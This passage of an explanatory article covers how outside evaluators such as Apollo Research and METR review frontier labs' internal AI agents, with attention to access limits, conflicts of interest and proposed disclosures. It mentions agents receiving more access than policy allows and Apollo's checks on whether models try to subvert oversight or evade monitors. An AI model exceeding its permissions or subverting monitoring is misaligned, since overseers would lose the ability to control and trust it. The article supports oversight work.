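The restrictions on conversation at OpenAI may matter as much as those on documents. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm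 something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

An engineer who knows that agents routinely receive more access than the written policy allows might therefore never speak to an assessor. Recent dismissals could make this more likely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes one of the two men's accounts. It also says that assessors can ask to meet more staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

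Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This omission is serious for internal agents because a company's researchers can ignore a sensible rule about credentials.

The terms are still better than those of a pilot at OpenAI in July and August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI accompanied both on site. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

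Reviewers can also depend financially on the companies they review. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments, which makes it easier to work without payment from those companies. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work. Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, in an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind. Even a well-funded nonprofit depends on the company for continued access, which no law yet guarantees.

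### What developers should disclose

Reviewers and regulators could learn more if companies reported the same facts about internal models at regular intervals. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. It would cover any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can also buy that model. They would start with four disclosures:

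1. Which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond.
2. How its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models.
3. What safeguards it applies to internal models.
4. What share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The fourth priority would help show how much authority people have kept. Charnock and colleagues' longer list also includes how long agents work without direction, who has access to them and which uses the company forbids, such as unsupervised access to customer data or GPU clusters. A list of forbidden uses would reveal more about agents' permissions than most of the four priorities, but they did not make it one of them.

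A report is hard to verify without access to the company, and Apollo Research's proposals concentrate on that access. *About Apollo* dates two of them to November 2026. One calls for public reports that test specific claims, and the other for lasting, deep access to check four claims that Apollo thinks every safety case about scheming should make. In Apollo's work at OpenAI, the four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

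The third claim is the most relevant to research agents because it requires evidence from their actual work. Apollo sells a tool for monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its argument for access doesn't depend on anyone buying that tool.

### Secrecy and competition

Companies fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described negotiations over having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Sources said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

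The concern about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Details of how an agent is monitored could also help someone evade the monitoring. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

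Publication could also worsen the race between companies. If one developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements, and publish only general summaries. They think the remaining risk to a company's reputation is worth accepting, since a regulator who finds poor safeguards early may prevent an accident.

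Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This would protect secrets, but readers would have to trust the reviewer's judgement, as they already do with METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.
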